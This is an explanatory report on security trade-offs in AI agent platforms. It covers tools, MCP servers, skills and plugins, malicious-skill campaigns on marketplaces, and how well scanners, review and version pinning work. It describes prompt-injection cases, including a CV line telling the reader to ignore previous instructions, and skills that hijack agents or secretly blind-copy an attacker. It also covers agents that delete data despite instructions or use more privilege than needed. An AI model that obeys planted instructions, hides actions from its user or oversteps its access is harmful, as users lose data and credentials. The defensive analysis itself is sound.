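# Security trade-offs in AI agent platforms: third-party tools, privileges and audit logs

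## Agent platforms and the trade between convenience and security

An agent platform is the software that runs a large language model as an agent. A model on its own only produces text. The platform lets it carry out tasks by connecting it to tools (operations such as reading a file, sending a message or running a command) and to credentials (the keys, tokens and logins that open a user's accounts). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples built mainly for programmers. Many platforms also accept third-party add-ons.

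The features that make an agent platform convenient also determine how much damage it can do. In early 2026, Clawdbot, an open-source agent that acts independently on its user's device, gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in a single week. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reports that researchers soon found gateways open to outsiders, credentials in plain text and excessive permissions.

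### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one GitHub project. A program called the harness passes text to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, and Claude Code follows much the same one.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of tools and their descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions from configuration files, and the current working directory. The developer's request comes last. Claude Code also loads notes it saved in earlier sessions and an instruction file from the project folder, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The context may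 therefore already contain text by several people, including some the developer has never met, before the developer types anything.

The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The model cannot execute the call itself, so the harness does, perhaps after checking a rule or asking the user. The harness needs some credential to do this. A command on the developer's computer runs under the developer's account, so Claude Code can do anything the developer could do from the command line. A request to GitHub carries an access token, and GitHub checks what that token permits.

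The harness then adds the result to the context and sends the enlarged text back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message with no tool call. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way. For example, the summary may omit a user's opening instruction to "leave the production server alone" while the user still relies on it.

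Claude Code saves a transcript of each message, tool use and result in a plaintext file on the user's computer, mainly so that the user can resume or rewind the work. A transcript on one employee's laptop may not be adequate for an employer investigating an incident, who needs an audit log, a record of who did what and when that is kept for review.

### Add-ons and where their code runs

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Without a standard, connecting M applications to N tools can take M × N separate pieces of software. With MCP, each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers should be "extremely easy to build". Anthropic's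 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, a fourfold rise within the year.

An MCP server may run on the user's machine or on somebody else's. A local server is a program that the user downloads, and it runs with the same privileges as the agent application, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. A remote server runs on its operator's computers. Its code cannot directly access the user's disk, but the operator receives whatever data the agent sends. The platform's safeguards may not cover either kind. According to Bolin, Codex confines only the command-line tool that it supplies, and MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

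A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task an agent can do, such as extracting tables from PDF files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads. At start-up, the harness puts only the skill's name and description into the context. If the model matches the description to a request, it loads the full instructions, which may refer to further files or include a step that runs a script. Only the script's printed output enters the context, not its source code, so the model has no other record of what the script did. Through Anthropic's API, the script runs in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network addresses and processes an agent can reach. In Claude Code, the same script has the user's full local privileges unless the user turns on isolation.

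Li and colleagues describe a weakness in how skills are approved. The user approves a skill based on the actions it declares, but the approval grants it every action open to the agent, including those it did not declare. The approval holds for every future session, even if the skill's text later changes. A skill's author can list the tools it needs, but the standard does not require platforms to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it.

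A plugin packages several such parts as one unit. In Anthropic's format, it can contain skills, MCP servers, definitions of helper agents, and hooks. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points, such as after every file edit, without a decision by the model. The plugin's code runs with the user's privileges, and an enabled plugin is part of every session, even when it isn't needed.

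ChatGPT plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI launched in 2023 and shut down in April 2024, were much stricter. They could perform only the operations that their developers had listed in a formal specification. Their code ran on the developers' servers, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the programming expertise that plugins required and the narrow range of things they could do. MCP came without mandatory review, and skills went further by replacing the formal interface with plain prose that anyone can write. Each successor has been easier to write for and harder to confine, though one product's failure does not prove that users will always reject a restrictive design.

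### Who has to trust whom

The user trusts the platform maker to show accurately what the agent is about to do and to enforce the limits it advertises. The platform maker relies on the user to judge what to install. That is a lot to ask of the user. As Kapner (2026) points out in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, installing a plugin means trusting its developer, and the developer's whole release pipeline, with the user's own level of access. An attacker who takes over the developer's account gains the same access.

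A marketplace is a public registry where people find and install add-ons. Its operator may offer many assurances about them or none. In Claude Code, a marketplace is a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch them, and any organisation can publish one. Anthropic checks each version of a plugin before it goes live in the company's own directory. Kapner, writing for the software company Red Hat in August 2026, describes a plugin marketplace with no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox at run time. A user therefore has to know which catalogue a plugin came from and what its operator does.

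Employers depend on staff to connect agents only to acceptable tools, and can also use settings to allow or block whole marketplaces. The outside service, GitHub in the example, has the least information for judging a request. It treats a valid credential as evidence that the account holder wants the request, and it often cannot tell whether the user, the agent or text written by a stranger prompted it.

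The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The protocol cannot enforce this rule, so it is followed only in applications whose developers have implemented it.

### Prompt injection and effective authority

A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code to find out what it will do, but an agent chooses its actions at run time based on text that strangers may have written. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) trace the problem to how a model picks its tools, which it does by reading free-text descriptions that the protocol does not validate. Anyone who can add text to a tool description, document or web page that the model reads can influence its next action without touching any code.

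Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Record, a security news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate. An automated screening system may obey the line instead of treating it as part of the CV.

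Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programs can dependably prevent by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that detectors, special training and labels around untrusted text all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. It suggests viewing a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it for the outsider's benefit. Unit 42 concludes that filters can block most injections, but that only removing tools and permissions protects with certainty. Removing them prevents only the actions that depended on them, and an attacker can still misuse whatever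 the agent keeps.

Least privilege is the old computer security principle that a program should hold only the authority its present task requires. Applying it to an agent requires knowing what the agent can do, which may be more than anyone intended. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's effective authority at time *t* as the set of operation–resource pairs that it can cause the system to perform at *t*, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. "Write to repository X" is one such pair. The set includes operations available through tools the agent has never used.

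Their running example is the GitHub task described above. To summarise the issues of one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools on that repository. If the developer has supplied a classic GitHub token with full repository scope, the agent has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. An instruction planted in a public repository has reportedly led an agent with such access to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A read-only token for the one repository would have prevented the attack, but it would also block later tasks, which may involve writing code to fix a failing build or working in another repository.

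An agent's authority also depends on how its tools combine. In a post on how tools describe themselves, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) observe that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. The risk depends largely on whether the same session also gives the agent text from strangers and a way to send data out. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so a reviewer who approves each tool separately can miss the risk.

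### Five design choices

The trade-off comes down to five decisions, which the platform maker, the employer and the user share between them.

| Choice | Easy setting | What it buys | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish tools | Anyone, without review | Users can find an add-on for almost any task. | A stranger's code or instructions may run with the user's privileges. |
| How much an agent can do | One broad grant | The agent rarely stops for lack of access. | One bad instruction can reach everything the grant covers. |
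| How long its access lasts | Until someone revokes it | Users sign in once and recurring tasks keep working. | A thief can use a stolen credential long after the task is over. |
| When it must ask | Rarely | Long tasks finish while the user does something else. | No person sees a harmful action before it happens. |
| What the platform records | Little | The platform stores less private data. | Investigators may be unable to establish what happened. |

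These settings affect one another. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a token with one all-inclusive permission makes the log less informative, because the permission no longer shows what the user meant each operation to do. The token is also harder to revoke, because doing so interrupts every task that depends on it. One safeguard can sometimes replace another. The protocol's maintainers find that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

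Requesting broad permissions can also be less convenient. The same guidance warns that users decline consent dialogs that list excessive permissions, so an application that requests everything at the outset may get nothing. Customers may also ask for light logging. Bolin explains that Codex sends each request to OpenAI complete in itself partly to support customers who have opted out of data retention. Light logging can conflict with the need to find out who was responsible for an agent's actions. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed accountability gaps among the new risks in its notice on the joint guidance on agents it released with security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

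### Harm with and without an attacker

Malicious tools are the most familiar source of harm. Li and colleagues report a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one community marketplace to steal credentials. For this kind of harm, the decision about who may publish tools matters most.

In the GitHub attack, by contrast, the agent used legitimate tools and a valid token but was misled by a stranger's text, so reviewing add-ons before publication would not have helped.

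An agent can also overstep without being attacked. Unit 42 mentions developers who lost data despite having explicitly written "Do not delete the database", and suggests that malicious use may not be the largest part of the problem, though it gives no figures for this. Parkinson and colleagues cite a more systematic test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less powerful one would have sufficed. Choosing such a tool does not in itself cause damage, but it means that agents do use privileges they don't need. Some mistakes are also permanent. Claude Code can undo the agent's file edits, but not its changes to remote databases and live services.

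Giving the agent less effective authority limits the damage in all three cases but causes more interruptions. Telling the cases apart afterwards is harder, because the outside service may receive the same well-formed request with the same valid credential in each case. Only a record of what the agent had read and run beforehand can distinguish an attack from a mistake.

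## How third-party tools reach an agent and how attackers use the route

A third-party tool goes through publication, discovery, installation, updates and execution on its way from its author's computer to a user's agent. Most attacks documented so far involve skills, but plugins and MCP servers follow much the same route.

### From author to agent

A skill's author usually publishes it on GitHub in a public repository, a project folder that keeps a history of every change to the code. A marketplace then lists the skill. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined two of the largest marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Both build their catalogues mainly by crawling public repositories, and neither vets what it lists.

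Users find skills through searches, lists of trending skills or advertisements, and judge them by signals such as install counts and GitHub stars. In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested how far users can trust these signals. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, AIR built a fake skill called brand-landingpage and promoted it through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. By design, it collected only the user's email address.

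Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the traces this test left on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill and the review of that proposal. The reviewer had nothing malicious to find, because the skill pointed the agent to a web address for further instructions and AIR changed the content there only after the skill had passed.

Installing a skill copies its files to a place where the agent will look for them. Liu and colleagues note that this typically happens with little scrutiny or confirmation. The user is often the only person checking at this step, and a proper check means opening every file the skill refers to.

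The author still controls the repository afterwards, so a later change can reach everyone who then installs or updates the skill, unless they have pinned it to one reviewed version. Once the agent starts using the skill, the remaining safeguards are the platform's approval prompts and sandbox, if the user has switched them on, and whatever caution the model shows.

### How a skill differs from ordinary software

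Programmers have long installed other people's code from public registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Malware is an old problem there too, and a malicious package, like a malicious skill, can steal whatever its user can read. But a skill also contains written instructions that an agent treats as having "roughly the authority of a user prompt", according to The Hacker News, whereas an npm package's documentation has no effect until a person reads it and decides to follow it.

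One email skill in the collection that Liu and colleagues studied contains instructions for the agent to blind-copy an attacker on any message with several recipients, without asking permission or mentioning the copy in conversation. A scan for malicious code could easily miss these instructions because they are in plain English and the skill is meant to send email.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in the malicious skills they confirmed. Of these, 84.2% were in the skills' main instruction files and only 8.5% in executable code. Many of the written elements tell the agent to run commands, such as one that downloads and starts a program. Even so, the attacker does not have to be a programmer. Liu and colleagues compare the difficulty to writing a phishing email.

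Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through any service the agent is already signed in to, without breaking any technical protection. Installing a malicious skill does not always lead to harm, because the model may refuse a suspicious instruction, but the user cannot count on this.

### Open and curated marketplaces

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent formerly called Clawdbot. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill there, and The Hacker News reports that this was the only restriction. After researchers found malware, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for signed-in users to report skills. ClawHub hides a skill by default once more than three users have reported it. Reporting helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and four hostile accounts would be enough to hide a legitimate skill.

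Anthropic is stricter with its own plugin directory and checks every new version. The skills.sh registry, run by the cloud company Vercel, falls between the two. It is open to the public but shows security scan results beside its listings.

Registries that let anyone publish skills grew very fast. Community registries indexed more than 98,000 skills within three months of launch, according to Liu and colleagues, and a later count in 2026 found about 1.2 million. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 by 16 February, according to the security firm Koi. People could hardly have reviewed every submission at that rate. OpenClaw's sudden popularity and the ease of writing skills also contributed to the growth. The counts give little indication of how many skills are useful.

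Curation gives users fewer add-ons and makes authors wait. It also makes both groups depend on one operator, and an attacker may break into that operator's systems, as happened to the code editor Cursor in October 2026.

### Mass publication on ClawHub

Koi audited the 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw bot and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. According to The Hacker News, the malicious skills posed as software that OpenClaw users might search for, such as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube downloaders and Google Workspace tools. Some were named with misspellings of "clawhub".

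The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed something else to install first. Mac users had to paste a script into the command line, and the script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a data-stealing program that criminals can obtain for $500–1,000 a month. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive containing a program that logged keystrokes. Both methods relied on users following setup instructions, as people normally do when installing software.

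A few other skills did not use a false prerequisite. Two working tools for the betting site Polymarket contained hidden code that gave an attacker remote access to the machine. Another skill sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824. The new ones included fake security scanners. Publishing a skill was free and required no review, so an attacker who lost one listing could upload another.

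### Copied skills altered later

An attacker who expects a tool to be checked when it is published can publish a harmless version and change it afterwards. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents such a case from July 2026 almost day by day.

On 2 July, someone using the GitHub name karli-paperclip copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an organisation with a very similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, identical to the originals, and one listing already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide to seven places in the repository, telling agents that the supported way to set up Paperclip began with downloading and running a program from the attacker's server. On Mac and Linux machines, that program looked for 127 files and locations likely to hold credentials, such as cloud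 logins and SSH keys (which open other computers), and sent back what it found. The skills reached eighth place on the skills.sh trending list the same day.

The main skill files, which a reviewer would open first, described ordinary tasks and did not contain the harmful command. They referred the agent to the guide only when Paperclip had to be installed or started.

The same person also uploaded two packages containing similar malware to PyPI. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, although downloads of both continued until 26 July. The skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. The comparison covers only one attacker and three uploads, but it suggests that more people were watching PyPI, the older registry, or that they had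 better tools for it.

By 2 August the install counters for the skill family totaled more than 1.7 million, with several near 300,000 each. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people and that it does not know how many victims there were. The skills shared a repository and referred to one another, so one user who installed the set may account for several installs.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names held in reserve for future attacks. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject and announced the findings together with its own free skill-analysis service (Zenity, 2026).

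### Taking over a trusted source

Building an audience for a fake skill takes time, so an attacker may instead take over a skill that people already use. A marketplace listing often identifies a repository by its owner's name and the project's name. If the owner abandons or renames the account, an outsider may be able to register the old name and supply different files from the same address, without any change to the listing.

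*Plugin4Shell*, which AIR published in September 2026, reports takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. These are the largest figures for this route. AIR presents the takeovers as a demonstration that an attacker does not need to plant a new skill, so the 134,000 is best read as the number of agents exposed, not the number of people whose data criminals stole. Both figures are AIR's own, and the company sells a vetted marketplace and a filter for add-ons.

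Criminals took over an OpenClaw plugin that same month. MemTensor, which develops memory software for agents, had published the plugin on npm and a related package on PyPI. According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, the attackers reportedly exploited MemTensor's automated release process to obtain its publishing tokens. They then released three malicious versions of the plugin and one of the PyPI package under MemTensor's name.

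The plugin's malicious code ran when the agent's gateway started or when the agent recalled something from memory. It stole cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. A user who had checked the publisher's identity would have found the right publisher. This is the release-pipeline risk that Kapner warned about.

### Impersonating a known product

The simplest impersonation is a working copy under a similar name. Users have little reason to suspect it because it does what the original does. Since July 2026, a campaign called TrojanPony has spread fake versions of popular Claude Code skills that install a password stealer on Windows (Zahn, *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*). OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026) reported almost 500 infected repositories as of 1 December. At the end of November, skills.sh still listed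 one copy and showed that it had passed three security scans.

Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions suffered a different kind of impersonation. The malicious software had Anthropic's real product name and sat in the place where users expected to find the real product. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, reconstructs how this happened:

1. An attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for it.
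2. The key opened a store of past agent sessions, and a small number of these contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into several of Cursor's internal tools and found more.
4. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put tampered copies of the Claude Code extension on the marketplace's cache, the server that holds copies ready for download.

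Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry that never held the malicious version. Neither Anthropic nor the registry made a mistake that a user could have spotted. The tampered copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine and tried to open a lasting connection to the attacker's server. Switching on the login service required administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, so the attacker could not have logged in to those. The extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker and left scripts that kept running after the user removed it.

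### A study of malicious skills in the wild

In the most careful count so far, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026. They searched the code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions, and flagged 4,287 candidates.

A suspicious pattern can be innocent, as when a program reads a stored key because it needs it to log in. The researchers therefore ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded its network traffic and file access. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 of the skills. Two researchers then reviewed each of these independently and together confirmed 157 as malicious. The marketplaces later removed or delisted all 157.

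The study classes 110 of the 157 skills as "Data Thieves", which download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. Another 16 are "Agent Hijackers", which try to override the agent's instructions and safety rules, and eight do both. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from one template, each imitating a different brand. All 85 included an assurance to the user that credentials would never be transmitted.

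A few skills attacked the platform itself. One redirected all requests meant for Claude to the attacker's server, so every prompt and document passed through it. Another, called Lark Agent, came with a configuration file that connected the user's agent to an MCP server for the attacker's workspace, with the login details already filled in. The tool would have worked immediately, and anything the agent saved through it could have gone to the attacker.

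The count of 157 is a minimum. The researchers sampled 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. Another 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed because they needed more than one session. If all 4,287 candidates were malicious, which is unlikely, the share of malicious skills would be 4.4%. Skills that matched none of the 14 patterns could add to that.

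### Why the counts differ

The confirmed share in the academic study is 0.16%, while the share in Koi's first audit is 11.9%. Security firms' published figures for OpenClaw skills also differ widely.

Koi counted skills on ClawHub at two points in time. The security firm Antiy reached the higher figure of 1,184 by counting malicious skills across the registry's whole upload history. That total can include skills that were gone by the time of a later scan, so dividing it by the registry's size on any one day would not give the share of skills that were malicious. Unit 42 cites a third figure, from the antivirus company Bitdefender, of about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed from OpenClaw's first few weeks.

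The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills and found a critical security issue in 534 of them (13.4%). Its staff confirmed malicious instructions in only 76 (1.9%). A critical issue can be an honest mistake, so 534 is not a count of attacks.

| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result | Security vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) | Yes |
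| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 824 (about 7.7%) | Yes |
| Antiy | ClawHub's upload history | Malicious skills | 1,184 (no comparable share) | Yes |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% | Yes |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills on ClawHub | Malicious instructions confirmed by a person | 76 (1.9%) | Yes |
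| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two other marketplaces | Malicious behaviour seen in tests and confirmed by two people | 157 (0.16%) | No |

OpenSourceMalware, a separate group, also reported the ClawHavoc campaign, so the counts from firms that sell protection are not necessarily wrong, even though those firms benefit when the problem looks large. Most of the gap between Koi's rate and the academic study's comes from one large source of malicious skills in each sample. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's first audit leaves six malicious skills among 2,857, or about 0.2%. Without its largest publisher, the academic sample has 72 among 98,380, or about 0.07%. These rates are fairly close, though the counts are small and the two teams used different tests. A high percentage mostly means that a mass campaign was running on that marketplace when the researchers looked.

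A user's chance of installing a malicious skill also differs from the share of listings that are malicious, because people choose skills from search results and trending lists, where attackers try to appear. The Paperclip copies were a handful of listings in a very large registry, but they were among its most installed skills that day.

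## What marketplace scanning, review and version pinning catch and miss

Marketplaces and agent platforms have seven main ways to check an add-on. Scanners and reviewers examine what it contains. Publisher verification, signing and version pinning establish who supplied it and whether it has changed since.

| Check | What it inspects | When | Cost to authors and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware signatures | Files, compared with known malware | At upload | Little, apart from false alarms |
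| Static code analysis | Source code, without running it | At upload | Authors have to answer false alarms |
| Review by a language model | Code and written instructions | At upload | About a cent per skill or less, and more false alarms |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer opens | Before listing | Days of waiting and fewer add-ons |
| Publisher verification | The account that publishes | At sign-up or upload | Authors give up some privacy |
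| Signing | Whether the files match the publisher's signature | At installation | Authors have to guard a secret key |
| Version pinning | Whether the files are the chosen version | At installation and updates | Users don't receive fixes automatically |

### How each check works

ClawHub sends skills to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. A malware signature is a fingerprint of a known malicious file, so it works against malware already in circulation. A newly written program has no signature yet, and neither does a paragraph of English that tells an agent to blind-copy an attacker.

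Static analysis examines code without running it. Simple tools search for suspicious patterns, while more elaborate ones trace whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running commands. Pattern searches often produce errors because they don't account for context. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the instruction files on ClawHub for commands that expose a secret. The pattern flagged 2,232 skills, largely because it also matched security warnings and placeholder text.

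A language model can check both code and written instructions, but reducing its false alarms can make it miss more real flaws. The same researchers gave a model 848 skills that static analysis had flagged for dangerous code. When the model was given only the lines around the suspect operation, 60.0% of the flaws it confirmed were real, and it kept 90.5% of the real ones. When it was given the whole function, its precision rose to 66.5%, but it rejected more than a third of the real flaws.

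Researchers still use human review as the standard for measuring the other checks, but it is slow. Two specialists needed about two person-months to label 3,428 flagged cases for the same study. At that pace, one person would need more than two years to review all 48,682 skills then on ClawHub, excluding updates. The specialists also disagreed fairly often about which code flaws an attacker could exploit. Their agreement score was about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

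Publisher verification ties an add-on to an account. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub and the smaller marketplace SkillsDirectory both rely on GitHub logins, while Skills.sh doesn't authenticate authors at all. Skills.sh lists a skill once somebody installs it using the marketplace's command-line tool with usage reporting switched on. A login shows who controlled an account on the day of publication, which is of limited use when the account is a week old or later changes hands. The researchers found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories whose names an outsider could have claimed. The most popular had 2,032 downloads. Verification can also reduce authors' privacy. ClawHub's API exposed the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account, even though GitHub does not show these addresses by default.

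A publisher signs an add-on by using a secret key to compute a code from its files, and the installer checks that code with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly these files, but not that they are harmless. An attacker who takes over a company's release process, as happened to MemTensor, may be able to issue malicious versions with a genuine signature.

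Version pinning usually relies on a commit hash, a 40-character identifier computed from the contents of a repository at one moment. Any change to those contents produces a different hash. A user who had pinned the copied Paperclip skills in the first week, when the skills were still harmless, would not have received the malicious guide that the attacker added later. But pinning also blocks repairs. Li, Guo and colleagues cite earlier research on ordinary software in which developers who let versions update freely had fewer outdated and vulnerable components.

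### How far scanners disagree

In March 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. To interpret these figures, Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub. They also scanned the skills on the two larger marketplaces with a free tool from the network company Cisco and had OpenAI's GPT-5.3 review them.

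| Scanner | Share flagged on ClawHub | Share flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 review | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Cisco's tool flagged similar shares of skills on both marketplaces, so much of the gap between the published rates seems to come from the scanners rather than the skills. Some of the gap may still reflect the skills themselves, because about 44% of ClawHub's skills contain scripts, compared with 12–16% elsewhere, and scripts give a scanner more to flag.

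The scanners also often flagged different skills. The five tools that covered Skills.sh all examined the same 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 that at least one tool flagged, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by just one tool and 33 by all five.

Among repositories whose skills had more than 1,000 installs, 61.4% contained at least one flagged skill, so a user who rejected every repository with an alert would rule out most of them. A large repository is more likely to contain a flagged skill simply because it has more skills.

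Many alerts arise because scanners read a skill without the project around it. A skill that logs in to servers and copies files looks alarming on its own but is ordinary in a project for server backups. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore randomly sampled skills that both Cisco's tool and GPT-5.3 had rated as serious risks and whose surrounding GitHub repositories they could obtain. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and code. Of 2,887 skill-repository pairs, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

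That figure is good evidence that most alerts are false, but it does not estimate how many skills are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the most alerts, because its skills have no linked repository. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, which would not be surprising even if one in ten were malicious. The method is also open to abuse, because an attacker can supply all the context the model checks for by copying a reputable project in full, as the Paperclip attacker did.

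### Why a good scanner still produces mostly false alarms

Even an accurate scanner gives mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a marketplace lists 50,000 skills, of which 250 (0.5%) are malicious. A scanner that detects 95% of malicious skills finds about 238 and misses about 12. If it also flags 5% of the 49,750 harmless skills, it raises about 2,487 false alarms. Roughly 9% of its 2,725 or so alerts are then true.

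The share of alerts that are true is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the malicious share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% barely changes this share, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises it to about half.

The share of skills that are malicious matters just as much. During a mass campaign like the one on ClawHub in February 2026, when Koi's first audit found about 12% of skills malicious, about 72% of the same scanner's alerts would be correct. An operator could reasonably block every flagged skill during such a campaign and send alerts to a reviewer when malicious skills are rarer.

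### Accidental flaws in honest skills

Most scanners look for malicious authors, but an honest author's mistake can also give an attacker a way in. Li, Guo and colleagues looked for such mistakes in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They assumed that the attacker could not modify the skill and had to rely on prompt injection.

For example, one skill in the collection sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, has it write a small program to find the chapters, and then runs that program. A sentence hidden in the book could make the model add other code, which the skill would also run, with access to the user's stored keys.

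The researchers first screened every skill with automated tools, then reviewed by hand all 3,428 cases that the four main detectors had flagged. Finally, to test whether an attack could reach the flaws, they reproduced 40 cases in an isolated environment and ran 200 of the flagged skills with a live agent.

Skills often rely on other people's software packages, and many of these were outdated. Among the 3,128 skills whose exact package versions the researchers could determine, 49.6% used a version with a publicly known flaw. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one such flaw was already public when the author published the skill, and a repaired version almost always existed. Six months later, authors had fixed only 1.7% of the problems that the researchers could recheck, although more than half of the affected skills had received an update by then.

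Input from the agent could reach the flawed part of the package in only 47 of the affected skills (3.0%). Many skills listed a package but never used it, or used a different part of it. Mistakes in the skills' own code were rarer but far more dangerous. Manual review confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by the agent could run as a command. In isolated tests, 21 of 22 such flaws were exploitable, compared with none of the 14 package flaws.

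The live agent executed the planted payload in 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of the 97, the agent had copied the attacker's text into a command line, and the shell, the program that interprets command lines, ran part of that text as a command before any of the skill's own code ran. Manual review had found no exploitable flaw in 56 of these skills. The payload reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 of the 200 cases (5.0%).

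The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the 48.5% figure is a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed against current agents. The researchers also tested the larger GPT-4o on five skills. It refused text that was recognisably code but let through values that looked like ordinary arguments, so a better model helps least when the attacker's text resembles what the skill expects.

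This weakness lies in how the harness runs commands, so the platform maker can repair it, but a marketplace cannot do so by removing skills. When the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that passes each argument to the program as plain text, the payload ran in 10.3% of the 97 skills, compared with 94.8% when they repeated the test with the shell. Skill authors did not have to change anything. Some commands need a shell, for example to chain programs together, so a platform that made this switch would have to provide another way to run them.

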